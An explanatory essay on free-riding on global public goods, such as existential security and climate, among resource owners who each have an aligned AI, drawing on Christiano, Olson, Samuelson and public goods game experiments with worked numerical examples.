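# Free-Riding on Global Public Goods Among Resource Owners with Aligned AI

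## The setting: owners with aligned AI, and goods nobody can be excluded from

A global public good is something that people all over the world can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can practically withhold from those who did not pay. A stable climate is the usual example. *Free-riding* means benefiting from such a good while leaving others to pay for it. When enough people free-ride, the good gets too little funding or none.

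Free-riding is far older than artificial intelligence, but it takes a particular form in one picture of the future, where AI systems are very capable and *aligned*, meaning that each competently does what its own user wants, which need not be what is good for everyone. Every person, firm or state that holds some of the world's resources (an *owner*) has such a system working to increase its *holdings*, the absolute amount it controls. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sketched this world in *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk. In his sketch, everyone has an AI assistant that makes money and fights wars on its user's behalf, then brings back the resources. Carlsmith thinks the picture is crude and rather alien. It is still useful because it sets aside the most familiar worry about AI, that it will disobey, and lets one ask what could still go wrong, in particular whether owners would contribute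 enough to the things they all depend on.

### The argument from shares

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives one reason to think that aligned AI might be nearly enough. He supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One would hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources then go, in expectation, to things humans like. That could fail if the unaligned AI were better at turning resources into more resources, so that its share grew at everyone else's expense.

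The strategy-stealing assumption rules this out. Whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of about the same size could do something equivalent, and come away with about as much *flexible* influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for, which matters because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. Money is the obvious case. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and an AI that works for a human both do well to get rich first, and until the spending starts the only difference is whose bank account the money lands in. (No actual stealing takes place. The term comes from game theory, and the aligned AI only has to search for plans as well as its rival does.)

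Christiano's arithmetic relies on a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, every player chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of a prize, and the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions just swaps their shares. Suppose 99 human groups and the unaligned AI play a symmetric game, and each group chooses its action with the same probabilities as the AI. By symmetry, each of the 100 players then expects 1/100 of the prize, so the humans together expect 99/100. More generally, for any whole number k above one, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever the unknown facts about the environment turn out to be.

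The proof assumes that the humans know enough about the AI's method to match it. Taylor calls this a major problem in the real world, where the right move depends on a player's position. But the proof does not require the 99 groups to cooperate. Each copies the AI's method independently, so in this model a group can keep its share without help from the others.

Christiano also gives a reason to care mainly about shares. The universe's potential depends mostly on facts about distant stars, which nobody can yet influence. Colonizing space sooner would secure somewhat more resources, but our decisions change the timing by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. So what people do now mostly affects how much weight each person's preferences get. If that is right, keeping one's share looks like an adequate goal for alignment. People would build AI that gathers resources for its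 user as well as any rival could, make sure the user stays in control of those resources, and decide later how to use them.

Christiano offers the assumption as a plausible default, and most of the post lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers the most important to be that humans might not manage to build aligned AI at all, which the present setting assumes will not happen. The premise that matters for public goods comes before the list. He expects groups of agents with diverse preferences to approach *efficient* outcomes, because if an outcome were not efficient, there would be some change that every agent would prefer. He adds that this is not obvious, "especially in light of bargaining failures". Wei Dai replied in a comment that the premise seems to amount to saying that coordination is easy, at least in the long run, and that it could well be hard.

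Free-riding is one way the premise can fail. All the owners may prefer everyone paying for some good to nobody paying for it, and still end up with nobody paying.

Christiano's claim about shares also has a large exception. He writes that decisions made now matter by changing the weights of different preferences "or by causing extinction". Whether humanity survives affects how much there is to share at all, and no owner can protect itself from extinction without also protecting most of the others.

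Christiano ends by noting that a majority can stop a troublesome minority instead of copying it. Rohin Shah's summary of the post gives the example of humans coordinating to shut down any unaligned AI. This seems correct, and it strengthens the case that a 99% majority would keep its position. Shah's agreement, however, was conditional on the humans not fighting among themselves. Unlike copying, stopping the hundredth group requires cooperation among the other 99. Those who help must use their own resources, but every other human owner becomes safer too, so owners can free-ride on the effort.

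### What makes a good public

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is *rivalrous* if one person's use leaves less for others. It is *excludable* if someone can, at reasonable cost, stop people who have not paid from using it. A good can have either property, both, or neither, so there are four kinds of good.

| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivalrous** | Private goods: a sandwich, a winter coat | Common-pool resources: fish in the open sea, groundwater under many farms |
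| **Not rivalrous** | Club goods: a film in a half-empty cinema, a streaming subscription | Public goods: street lighting, a flood wall |

Of the two properties, the lack of exclusion is the main reason these goods go unfunded. In *Public goods and government action*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2015) describes two reactions to a costly good that is open to all. Some people are tempted to free-ride. Others would pay their part but hold back because they know that free-riders exist and have no assurance that enough people will contribute. Only the first group is free-riding in the strict sense, though the good goes unfunded either way.

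Anomaly quotes David Hume, who described most of this problem in 1739. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can easily learn what the other thinks and sees that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part. A thousand people cannot, because they struggle even to agree on a plan, and once they have one, "each seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expence". A good with worldwide benefits has far more than a thousand beneficiaries. Anomaly points out that the parties may then be unable to find one another, and that negotiators can no longer tell free-riders from honest holdouts.

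In economics, a "good" is anything that satisfies somebody's desire, so a public good need not benefit everyone. A park is a public good for people who like trees and a nuisance for a neighbour with a pollen allergy. If that neighbour declines to pay for it, they are an honest holdout, not a free-rider. We therefore need to know whether an owner benefits before accusing them of free-riding.

A good's place in the table can also change. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020), which develops the work of the political economists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, treats both properties as matters of degree and argues that excludability depends on the technology and institutions of the time. Anyone with an aerial could watch broadcast television until companies began to scramble the signal and rent out decoders. This turned it into a club good and made free-riding much harder. AI that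 can monitor use cheaply might move other goods in the same direction, but it cannot do so for goods whose benefits arrive everywhere or not at all.

Four goods with worldwide reach matter most for owners with aligned AI, and they are public to different degrees.

- **Existential security** is a lasting low probability of human extinction or an equally irreversible catastrophe. It is close to a pure public good, because an asteroid that misses the Earth misses it for everyone, and the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) expects individual nations to underinvest in reducing disaster risk for exactly this reason.
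- **Basic research** is partly public: any number of people in any country can use a finding at once, but its discoverers can keep it secret, or patent some of what follows from it.
- **Shared knowledge**, such as Wikipedia or free software, is public largely by choice, since copies cost almost nothing and the people who make it have decided not to charge at the door.
- **A stable climate** is public as an outcome, because a tonne of carbon dioxide that stays out of the air in one country slows warming in all of them, though the atmosphere's limited room for emissions is a common-pool resource that each emitter uses up.

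### Obedience, shares and the total

It is easy to confuse three questions about this world: whether the AI obeys its user, whether owners keep their shares, and whether the total outcome is as good as those same owners could have made it. The outcome can fall short even when the AI obeys and owners keep their shares.

An owner can lose its share of resources even if its AI obeys it perfectly. Carlsmith imagines "locust-like" values, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn up a whole galaxy if that let it reach the next one 1% faster. An owner who wanted to use the galaxy for something else cannot make that trade, and so may fall behind. Small owners could also lose out to a coalition. Taylor proves that in some symmetric games a majority acting together can take nearly the whole prize, so the 99% argument does not protect an owner with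 a tenth or a thousandth of the world from everybody else.

Shares, in turn, do not guarantee a good total. Two states in an arms race can stay exactly level for decades even though both would have preferred smaller arsenals and the savings. Carlsmith calls this a *negative-sum dynamic*, competition that leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative, and he complains that people too often conflate it with the locust problem. He is right that the two call for different remedies, since rival states can gain from a deal but a locust cannot, because it wants the waste. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about negative-sum dynamics. Nobody wants them, and better technology may make commitments easier to trust, though he admits that coordination is hard in practice.

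Free-riding on public goods reduces the total amount of resources. Taylor's model cannot represent this loss because its shares add up to one whatever the players do. In an invented example, ten owners hold 10 units each. Each can put 1 unit into a public good, such as protection against a pandemic, and every unit contributed saves each of the ten owners 0.3 units of losses. If nobody contributes, each owner has 10 units. If everybody contributes, each gives up 1 unit, gains 3, and ends up with 12. Each owner has a tenth of the total in both cases, but the total rises from 100 to 120 when everybody contributes.

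Economists call the first world a case of *underprovision*. The right amount of a public good is where the cost of one more unit equals its total value to everyone who benefits. Here the first unit costs 1 and is worth 3 to the ten owners combined, so supplying none is far too little.

If nine owners contribute and the tenth keeps its unit, the nine have 11.7 units each and the tenth has 12.7. That is more than the 12 it would have had by contributing, and its share rises from 10% to about 10.8%. Free-riding can therefore change the owners' shares as well as the total, a possibility that Lukas Finnveden, thinking of small groups, raised against Christiano's argument. The tenth owner's AI has done nothing wrong by its user's standards. But the other nine owners' AIs can make the same calculation, and if they all act on it, every owner is back at 10 units.

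## Why each owner pays too little, and how the size of a share matters

The ten owners in the earlier example go without protection whose benefit to the group is three times its cost, because each counts only its own benefit. In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson gave a mathematical form to the general rule for how much of a public good a group should buy. The rule uses each owner's *marginal rate of substitution*, or MRS, which is the amount of private goods (money, say) that the owner would give up for one more unit of the public good.

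### What the group should buy and what one owner buys

The *Samuelson condition* holds when the owners' rates, added together, equal the cost of one more unit:

MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = cost of one more unit

Suppose the next unit costs 1 and each of three owners would give up 0.6 for it. If each pays 0.4, they can buy the unit with 0.2 left over, and all three are better off, so the original amount was inefficient. If the amounts they would give up instead add up to less than the cost, the owners gain by buying one unit less and dividing the savings. Neither improvement is possible when those amounts add up to exactly the cost.

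We add the rates because everyone uses the same unit of a public good. Only one person can eat a sandwich, so each buyer compares only their own rate with the price. Bergstrom's lecture notes, *Allocation and Distribution* (2002), give the picture that Howard Bowen drew in 1943. Economists add up the quantities people want at a given price for private goods, but the values people put on a given quantity for public goods.

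An owner acting alone drops everyone else's terms from the sum. Owner i keeps buying only until

MRSᵢ = cost of one more unit

and buys nothing if the very first unit is worth less to it than it costs. The missing terms are all positive, so the owner stops too early. In one of Bergstrom's examples, two people each have utility equal to their private goods plus the square root of Y, the amount of the public good, and a unit of Y costs one unit of private goods. Each values a little more Y at 1/(2√Y) per unit. Adding the two values and setting the sum equal to 1 gives Y = 1, the efficient amount. If one of the two owns everything and cares only about themselves, they set their own value equal to 1 and buy a quarter of a unit.

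The efficient amount can depend on who owns what. Bergstrom gives the example of a couple, Claude and Dorothy, who have 100 units to divide between private and public goods. Claude values the public good more. If Dorothy gets all the private goods, the efficient amount of the public good is 50. If they get equal private goods, it is 60, and if Claude gets them all, it is about 67. "Too little" therefore means too little given some distribution of holdings. In the example below, the efficient amount is the same however the owners divide the world.

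### A worked example: paying to avoid catastrophe

The numbers in this illustration are invented, unlike the economist Charles Jones's estimates of what reducing AI risk is worth. The future is worth 1,000 units if no catastrophe happens. G is the total that all owners spend on prevention, and

risk = 10% × e^(−G/10)

With no spending the risk is 10%, and every 10 units of spending removes about 63% of whatever risk remains. An owner with share s gets

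s × 1,000 × (1 − risk) − its own spending

Each owner takes the others' spending as given and chooses what is best for itself. We want to find a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no owner can do better by changing only its own.

One more unit of spending removes a tenth of the remaining risk. To an owner with share s, that is worth s × 1,000 × risk/10, or s × 100 × risk. The unit costs 1, so the owner stops when

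risk = 1% / s

which requires total spending of G = 10 × ln(10s). A sole owner of everything spends 23.0 and leaves a risk of 1%.

With several owners, the one with the largest share is the last to stop paying. It stops once the risk has fallen to 1% divided by its share. At that point, another unit of spending is worth less than one unit to every smaller owner, so they pay nothing. **The remaining risk is therefore 1% divided by the largest share**, capped at 10%, the risk when nobody spends anything.

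| Who owns the world | Total spending | Risk left | Total value after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 23.0 | 1% | 967.0 |
| One owner with half, ten with 5% each | 16.1, all by the largest | 2% | 963.9 |
| Four equal owners | 9.2 | 4% | 950.8 |
| Ten equal owners | 0 | 10% | 900.0 |

The Samuelson condition adds up all the owners' benefits. Shares always sum to one, so this gives 100 × risk = 1 in every row. The efficient risk is therefore always 1%, and any higher risk means underprovision. Ten equal owners already spend nothing, so having more of them doesn't make the outcome worse.

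I find the second row the most surprising. Eleven owners do far better than four equal ones because one of the eleven owns half the world. That owner captures most of the available gain for everybody, even though it ignores half of the benefits. We can learn little from the number of owners until we know the size of the largest.

The sole owner reaches the efficient amount only because the example counts benefits in proportion to holdings, which leaves out benefits to people who own nothing. The example is therefore not a general argument for concentrating ownership. If those people's lives count too, the sole owner spends too little, like Bergstrom's selfish person. Owners with moral aims also need separate treatment, because the comparison between concentrated and dispersed ownership may differ for them.

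Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* proves the same pattern for a general class of games with two players. Each player places some value on a working system and has some cost of effort, and the chance that the system works depends on their total effort. The player with the higher ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort. Unlike the example, the paper also allows costs to differ between players, so the one who pays need not be the one who could do the job most cheaply. A large owner with an inefficient prevention programme might fund all of it while a small owner with a much better programme contributes nothing.

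The kind of good also matters. Varian contrasts total effort with a *weakest-link* good, where safety depends on the smallest effort, as when a pathogen could escape from the most careless laboratory. The player with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost then determines the outcome. Suppose one owner has 90% of the world and another has 10%. If total spending counts, the large owner spends enough to reduce the risk to 1.1%. If only the smaller of the two efforts counts, the small owner's first unit of spending is worth exactly what it costs, so it spends nothing and the risk stays at 10%. If each had spent 16.1, the risk would have fallen to 2%. The large owner's willingness to pay helps only if it can also pay for the small owner's precautions.

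Varian finds that when identical owners contribute to a weakest-link good, the best equilibrium is also the efficient outcome. In worse equilibria, each owner contributes too little because the others do, so assurance that the others will contribute matters more than an incentive to stop free-riding.

### Large payers and small free-riders

The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of politics on this arithmetic in 1965. In his dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson 2008), he imagines one member of a group acting for the common good. Each member gets a tenth of the benefit if the group has ten identical members, and a millionth if it has a million. Farmers who would all gain from a tariff may still not pay dues to an organization that lobbies for one. Olson points out that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organization that mainly represents them.

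According to Olson, a group can overcome free-riding if it is small enough for its members to bargain, or if it has *selective incentives*, which are private rewards and penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. For example, a trade union that controls hiring can deny jobs to workers who don't contribute.

The effect of group size on voluntary effort depends on whether new owners bring new stakes or divide existing ones. In Varian's model, if each newcomer brings a new stake as large as everyone else's, voluntary effort stays constant while the efficient amount rises, so the gap grows but the good is still provided. In the worked example, voluntary spending falls to zero because the owners divide a fixed world. Each new owner leaves smaller stakes for the rest, even though one owner's safety from extinction doesn't reduce another's.

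Olson called a group *privileged* if at least one member would gain by paying the whole cost of some of the good alone, and he presumed that such a group would get the good. The four equal owners are such a group. If nobody pays, each expects 225. If one owner pays the full 9.2, it expects 230.8, but each of the other three expects 240.

In *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), the political scientist Michael Taylor (not the Jessica Taylor of the theorem about shares) doubts that we can presume anything when more than one member is willing to pay. They may be playing Chicken, in which each wants someone else to give way and all do badly if nobody does. In the example, the equilibrium fixes the total at 9.2 but not how the four owners divide it, so they have plenty of room to fight over the division.

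He also counts a group as privileged if some of its members would gain by paying together. The ten equal owners are such a group. Any two of them could agree to act as one owner with a fifth of the world, spend 6.9 between them and halve the risk to 5%. Each of the two would gain 1.5. The other eight would gain 5 each without paying, which makes it hard to find volunteers.

Michael Taylor's main objection is that in Olson's model, owners choose only once, whereas most real contributions recur. An owner who chooses repeatedly can contribute only as long as enough others do. This conditional cooperation gets harder as the group grows, which is the effect of group size that Taylor takes most seriously.

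Unequal shares lead to what Olson calls the "exploitation of the great by the small". In the second row of the table, prevention raises the expected value of the future by 80. The large owner gets 40 of that and pays 16.1, while the ten small owners together get the other 40 and pay nothing. The large owner still gains more than it pays, so it has no reason to stop.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied the idea to military alliances, where deterring a common enemy protects every member. In their simplest example, Big Atlantis buys as much defence as it would have bought alone. That is already more than its ally Little Atlantis wants, so Little Atlantis buys none. They then allow for *income effects*. A country that has already spent heavily on defence has less left for everything else and becomes less willing to buy more, so the smaller ally may contribute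 something, though still less than in proportion to its size.

They compared this prediction with defence spending in NATO in 1964. The United States, by far the largest economy, spent 9.0% of its national product on defence. Germany spent 5.5%, Belgium 3.7%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg, the smallest, 1.7%. The fit is decent but not close, with a correlation of about 0.49 between the fourteen members' rankings by size and by share of national product spent on defence. Much of the misfit is due to Portugal, which was second smallest and spent 7.7%. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.73. Zeckhauser later explained that Portugal still controlled its colonies, so its army was partly a private good.

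Olson and Zeckhauser also describe a case in which the disproportion should disappear. A country in an all-out war may need security so badly that it does not reduce its own effort when an ally contributes more. Britain, for example, maintained its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilized. Owners might behave the same way if they thought extinction was imminent, but this does not help with a risk that most of them consider remote.

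### When extra money changes nothing

Suppose an outside donor gives 5 units to prevention in the world of four equal owners. Each owner still stops spending once the risk falls to 4%, which takes a total of 9.2 units from any source, so the four cut their combined spending from 9.2 units to 4.2. Economists call this *crowding-out*. The risk stays the same, and the donor has in effect given the owners 5 units. A gift lowers the risk only if it exceeds 9.2 units.

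A tax can fail in the same way. If a government takes 1 unit from each of the four owners and spends it on prevention, and each was already giving at least that much, together they cut their voluntary giving by exactly 4 units, so total spending on prevention doesn't change.

Warr (1983) proved a related result about redistribution, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalized it in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). If wealth moves between people who all contribute to a public good, and the transfers are small enough, the total supply does not change. Those who gain wealth give more and those who lose it give less, and surprisingly, the two changes cancel exactly, whatever the contributors' preferences.

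Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, give a short proof. A contributor enjoys the gifts of others as if they were part of its own wealth. How much of the good it wants in total, G, therefore depends on its wealth wᵢ plus everyone else's gifts, G₋ᵢ. If richer contributors always want more of the good, we can run this relationship backwards and write

wᵢ + G₋ᵢ = hᵢ(G)

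where hᵢ(G) is the combined wealth and gifts at which contributor i would want exactly G. Now add this up over all n contributors. Their wealth sums to W, and each gift appears n − 1 times, once for every contributor who did not make it:

W + (n − 1)G = h₁(G) + h₂(G) + … + hₙ(G)

Individual wealth has dropped out. G depends only on W, which a transfer among contributors leaves unchanged.

The result depends on three conditions, which matter a lot for owners of the world's resources. The transfer must be among contributors only, nobody can lose more than they were giving, and everyone must care about the total supply rather than their own gift as such. James Andreoni's theory of *warm glow* drops the last assumption. If people also enjoy giving, their own gifts and other people's are not perfect substitutes, so crowding-out is incomplete.

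Neutrality also requires contributors to ignore their own effect on prices. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that it fails if contributors account for how their contributions change the relative price of private goods, even if they are all identical countries. An owner with a quarter of the world would surely notice its effect on prices.

The limit on the size of transfers is especially tight when the good is cheap. The worked example needs a small change before the neutrality theorem applies, because moving shares of the future changes what prevention is worth to each owner. Suppose instead that the owners start with 1,000 units in total, pay for prevention out of them, and lose whatever is left if catastrophe comes. Four owners with 250 each then spend about 9.5 in total, or 2.4 each if they split it equally. The theorem covers transfers of up to 2.4 units, less than 1%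 of anyone's holdings. If 50 units move from each of three owners to the fourth, the fourth pays for all the prevention, spending about 13.8, and the risk falls from 3.9% to 2.5%. So the distribution of holdings can matter a great deal to the supply of existential security, despite the theorem.

That shift from equal to unequal holdings made everyone safer. In *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, Andreoni and Kanbur (2007) list the reverse effect, that making incomes more equal can reduce the supply of a public good, among the surprises of the 1986 paper. Faias and colleagues describe an even stranger result from Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler. If two people who contribute nothing each give a dollar to a third who does contribute, the third may contribute so much more that all three end up better off.

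I doubt that small owners could use this trick to fund existential security. In the earlier example, one large owner has 500 units and ten small owners have 50 each. If each small owner gives the large owner 1 unit, the large owner receives 10 units but spends only about 0.2 of them on prevention. It could already have spent more before the transfer, but it had stopped because further spending was not worth it to an owner of half the world.

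The model may also be a poor description of how people behave. As Faias and colleagues recount, Andreoni showed in 1988 that in the model only the richest give when there are many potential givers, which is not what charities observe. Other economists have called the neutrality results "apparently implausible". The model is best read as describing what owners would do if they cared only about the total supply and their own private goods, and calculated correctly.

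Finally, owners will choose among several public goods at once. Cornes and Itaya (2004) show in *Models with Two or More Public Goods* that voluntary giving then typically produces the wrong mix of goods as well as too little overall. For example, if the largest owner cares about the climate but not about pandemics, the world may be protected well against climate change but poorly against pandemics.

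### Patient funders and the order of moves

So far the owners have all moved at once. Varian shows that when they move in turn, the total is never higher and can be lower. Give one owner 60% of the world and another 40%. If they choose at the same time, the larger spends 17.9 and leaves a risk of 1.7%. If the larger can visibly commit to its spending first, it does better to spend nothing. The smaller owner then finds it worthwhile to spend 13.9, and the risk is 2.5%. The larger owner expects 585 instead of 572, and the world is less safe. (Threatening to spend nothing would not work if they moved together, because the larger owner would want to pay after all.)

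Time also matters because some owners are more patient than others. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) studies a philanthropist who funds a public good alongside others and can spend now or invest and spend later. These funders may differ in their *rate of pure time preference*, the rate at which they discount benefits merely because they come later. Trammell argues that the patient funder has to consider how its spending schedule affects everyone else's.

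The patient funder may crowd out impatient funders' spending whether it spends early or waits. If it spends early, they can cut back and use the money for themselves. If it waits, they can still cut back if they know it is holding a reserve and expect it to pay later. It would do best if they spent their money first without counting on its help, but its reserve may be hard to hide.

Waiting is also dangerous for existential security in particular, because money saved for prevention is useless after the catastrophe. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that there is no simple model or empirical finding about how the cost of reducing such risks changes over time. Without one, a patient owner cannot tell whether investment returns make up for the risk of waiting.

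### Owners who want a bigger share

All these owners want as much as possible for themselves in absolute terms. Some owners might care more about their share instead, and Christiano's argument gives them a reason to if shares determine how much influence each set of values has over the long-run future.

An owner's decision can depend on whether it wants to maximize its holdings or its share of the total. Suppose two owners have 100 units each, and one can spend 20 on a good that doubles whatever both have left. If it pays, it ends up with 160 and the other with 200. An owner maximizing its holdings would pay, because 160 is more than 100. An owner maximizing its share would refuse, because its share would fall from 50% to 44.4%. A good that multiplies everyone's holdings by the same factor can't raise the payer's share, however large the factor.

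Many owners would care about both. Michael Taylor models them with what he calls Games of Difference, in which a player maximizes

λ × own payoff + (1 − λ) × (own payoff − the other's payoff)

where λ is between 0 and 1. Here paying gains the owner 60 units in absolute terms and puts it 40 units behind its rival, so it pays if 60λ is greater than 40(1 − λ), that is, if λ is above 0.4. A moderately competitive owner still contributes to a good this productive. Taylor fears that concern for relative position matters most in relations between states.

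Owners who maximize their share can still have reason to pay for public goods. Doubling everyone's holdings leaves shares unchanged, but preventing extinction raises an owner's expected share if the owner counts extinction as having a share of zero. In the earlier example, an owner with 500 of the world's 1,000 units pays for prevention out of its holdings. It spends about 16 units if it maximizes its expected holdings and about 22 if it maximizes its expected share. Spending shrinks the world's total as well as the owner's holdings, so its share falls by only about half the percentage that its holdings do. Competitive owners are therefore a bigger worry for goods that make everyone richer, such as basic research, than for goods that keep everyone alive.

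An owner who contributes to a public good still loses share to those who don't. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that smaller groups have less incentive to contribute to public goods, including by not raising the chance of extinction, yet benefit equally from what larger groups contribute. So smaller groups may end up with a disproportionate fraction of the world's resources.

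The owner with half the world is the only one that pays. In a single round it pays 16.1 out of its 500, and its share drops only to 49.2%. If a similar danger arises ten times, and between rounds everyone's remaining holdings grow at the same rate until the total is back to 1,000, the large owner's share falls to about 42%. Because its share is smaller, the risk it is willing to leave rises from 2% to 2.4%.

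Wei Dai objects more broadly that the theorem behind the argument from shares covers only unit-sum games, which are mathematically equivalent to zero-sum games. He thinks the real world is clearly not zero-sum. His example has two players, A and B. A values its own victory at 3 and B's at 2. B values its own victory at 3 and A's at 0. If both lose, both get 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same options. If B also passes, each has a 50% chance of winning.

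We solve the game from the end. B would press the button, since that gives it 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, more than the 1.5 it expects from passing. A can therefore expect only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if it passes. Pressing the button gives A 1.8 and surrendering gives it 2, so A surrenders. Both players had the same button, but B won because A cared more about avoiding the outcome in which both lose. A could copy B's strategy only by taking a risk it considers worse than defeat. A's surrender keeps both players safe, but only A gives something up for that safety.

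Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that once alignment is essentially solved, the situation is mostly unit-sum for people who care about the very long run, because the amount of long-run resources they want is mostly fixed, with a few exceptions. Dai's counterexample was a race into space. Two players each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one by burning what they have, and each gets a part of the second galaxy in proportion to how much it burns. In equilibrium, each burns half of its holdings and they split the second galaxy equally, which they could have done while burning almost nothing. Greenblatt doubts that a real race would be so wasteful, because he thinks a tiny fraction of available resources could send probes at close to the maximum speed.

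That dispute is about physics, and neither claims to have settled it. Even if Greenblatt is right about space, owners with aligned AI still face a public goods problem. Extinction before anyone reaches other stars would leave nothing to divide, and the table above shows how much of that risk self-interested owners might tolerate.

### What aligned AI changes

Aligned AI would make the owners' calculations more accurate, which could raise or lower their contributions. People now support public goods partly out of habit or a vague sense that their own contribution makes a difference. In the world of ten equal owners, an AI instructed to increase its user's holdings would correctly advise spending nothing on prevention.

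An owner's AI might also point out benefits the owner had overlooked. Suppose the owner of half the world believes the risk of catastrophe is 2% when it is 10%. At 2%, the first unit of prevention is worth exactly 1 to this owner, so it spends nothing. Once its AI corrects the mistake, it spends 16.1. The same correction doesn't change what an owner of 5% of the world spends, because the first unit is worth only 0.5 to that owner even at the true risk.

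Owners might also learn that the future is worth far more than they had thought. If it is worth 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the ten equal owners start to pay and reduce the risk from 10% to 1%, but the efficient risk also falls, to 0.1%. Similarly, halving the cost of prevention halves both the efficient risk and the risk that a paying owner will accept. As long as anyone is paying, the remaining risk is the efficient risk divided by the largest share, so better information and technology can make everyone safer without closing the gap between the two risks.

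The calculations above apply to owners who want only to increase their own holdings. The number of such owners does not depend on how well their AI can calculate, so aligned AI need not make people more selfish. An owner who wants to contribute fairly, or who enjoys giving, can have an AI that finds the best way to do it.

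## Experiments on free-riding by people and by AI agents

For decades, economists have used laboratory games to test whether people free-ride as the theory predicts. Researchers now run the same games with AI agents.

### The public goods game

In the standard game, each of N players starts with e tokens and privately chooses how many to contribute, cᵢ. The experimenter multiplies the contributions by a factor m and splits the result equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. Player i ends the round with

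payoffᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + (m/N) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The factor m lies between 1 and N. A contributed token therefore produces more than one token for the group but returns only m/N of a token to the player who gave it. Economists call m/N the *marginal per capita return*.

Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and m is 1.6, so that the return is 0.4. They contribute 20, 10, 10 and 0. Their 40 tokens become 64, and each player receives 16. The player who gave everything ends with 16 tokens, the two who gave half with 26, and the free-rider with 36. Each would have ended with 32 if everyone had given everything, and with 20 if no one had given anything, which is still more than the most generous player got. A player loses 0.6 tokens on every token contributed, whatever the others do, so a purely self-interested player gives nothing.

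### What people do

People typically contribute about half of their tokens in the first round and much less by the last. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses 50% in the first round and 15% in the tenth as its human benchmarks. In the experiment behind *Justine Effect*, average contributions fell from 10.98 Czech crowns in the first round to 2.98 in the sixth. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites a figure for whole games, in which people contribute 37.7% of their endowments on average.

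Many people are *conditional cooperators*, who give if others give, so a few free-riders are enough to make them give less each round. The decline therefore does not show that people learn to be selfish. Bin Tareaf simulated players who cooperate conditionally, and their contributions fell from 48% of the endowment to 7%.

*Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) pooled 27 studies with 711 groups to see what raises or lowers contributions. People gave more when the return was higher, when they could communicate, and when they stayed in the same group. They gave less when they had played such games before or when they started with unequal endowments.

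Group size is on neither list, and the formula suggests why it might have no consistent effect. If a group grows from four to eight while m stays at 1.6, the return to each player falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and Zelmer's result about returns implies that people will give less. If the experimenter instead keeps the return at 0.4, each token produces 3.2 tokens for the larger group, and a contributor loses no more than before. When a fixed amount of resources is divided among more owners, they are in the first situation.

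Rich players in the standard game lack a reason to contribute that an owner of half the world would have. The owner gets half the benefit of preventing a catastrophe, whereas a rich player gets the same return on a token as a poor one. This difference may explain why the finding about unequal endowments seems to conflict with Olson's "exploitation of the great by the small", as does the tendency of the rich in these experiments to give a smaller share of their endowments than the poor.

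Many experiments let players pay to reduce the earnings of others, usually those who gave little. In *Justine Effect*, this kept contributions from collapsing, and they rose from 11.06 crowns at the start to 12.38 by the last round. Expressing disapproval without this kind of punishment may work only for a while. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, groups played for 40 rounds. Contributions rose throughout when players could punish, but rose and then declined when they could only express disapproval.

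Punishment also uses up money, though, and the group can end up poorer even if everybody contributes more. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. They measured earnings on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everybody contributes fully. Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. (Contributions were high even without punishment, probably in part because some of the games let players chat or started their money in the public fund.)

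Results varied widely around the average. In a second round of experiments, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. The best predictor of whether earnings would rise or fall was whether players could communicate, so owners who plan to punish free-riders should probably talk to them first.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Preventing some disasters takes a minimum total effort. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the *collective-risk game* in 2008 to study this problem, with climate change in mind. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose it with a probability they knew from the start.

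At a 90% risk, players who each pay 20 units keep the other 20, while players who all pay nothing expect to keep only 4. At a 10% risk, the group does better if everyone pays nothing, because each player then expects to keep 36. According to *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), human groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. The failures at 10% were sensible, but the groups that failed at 90% missed a target that was worth far more to every member than a fair share of it cost.

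Free-riding is less tempting here than in the standard game. If five players have each paid 20 units, the sixth is certain to keep 20 units by paying as well, but can expect only 4 by not paying. However, the players may not trust one another to pay enough to reach that point.

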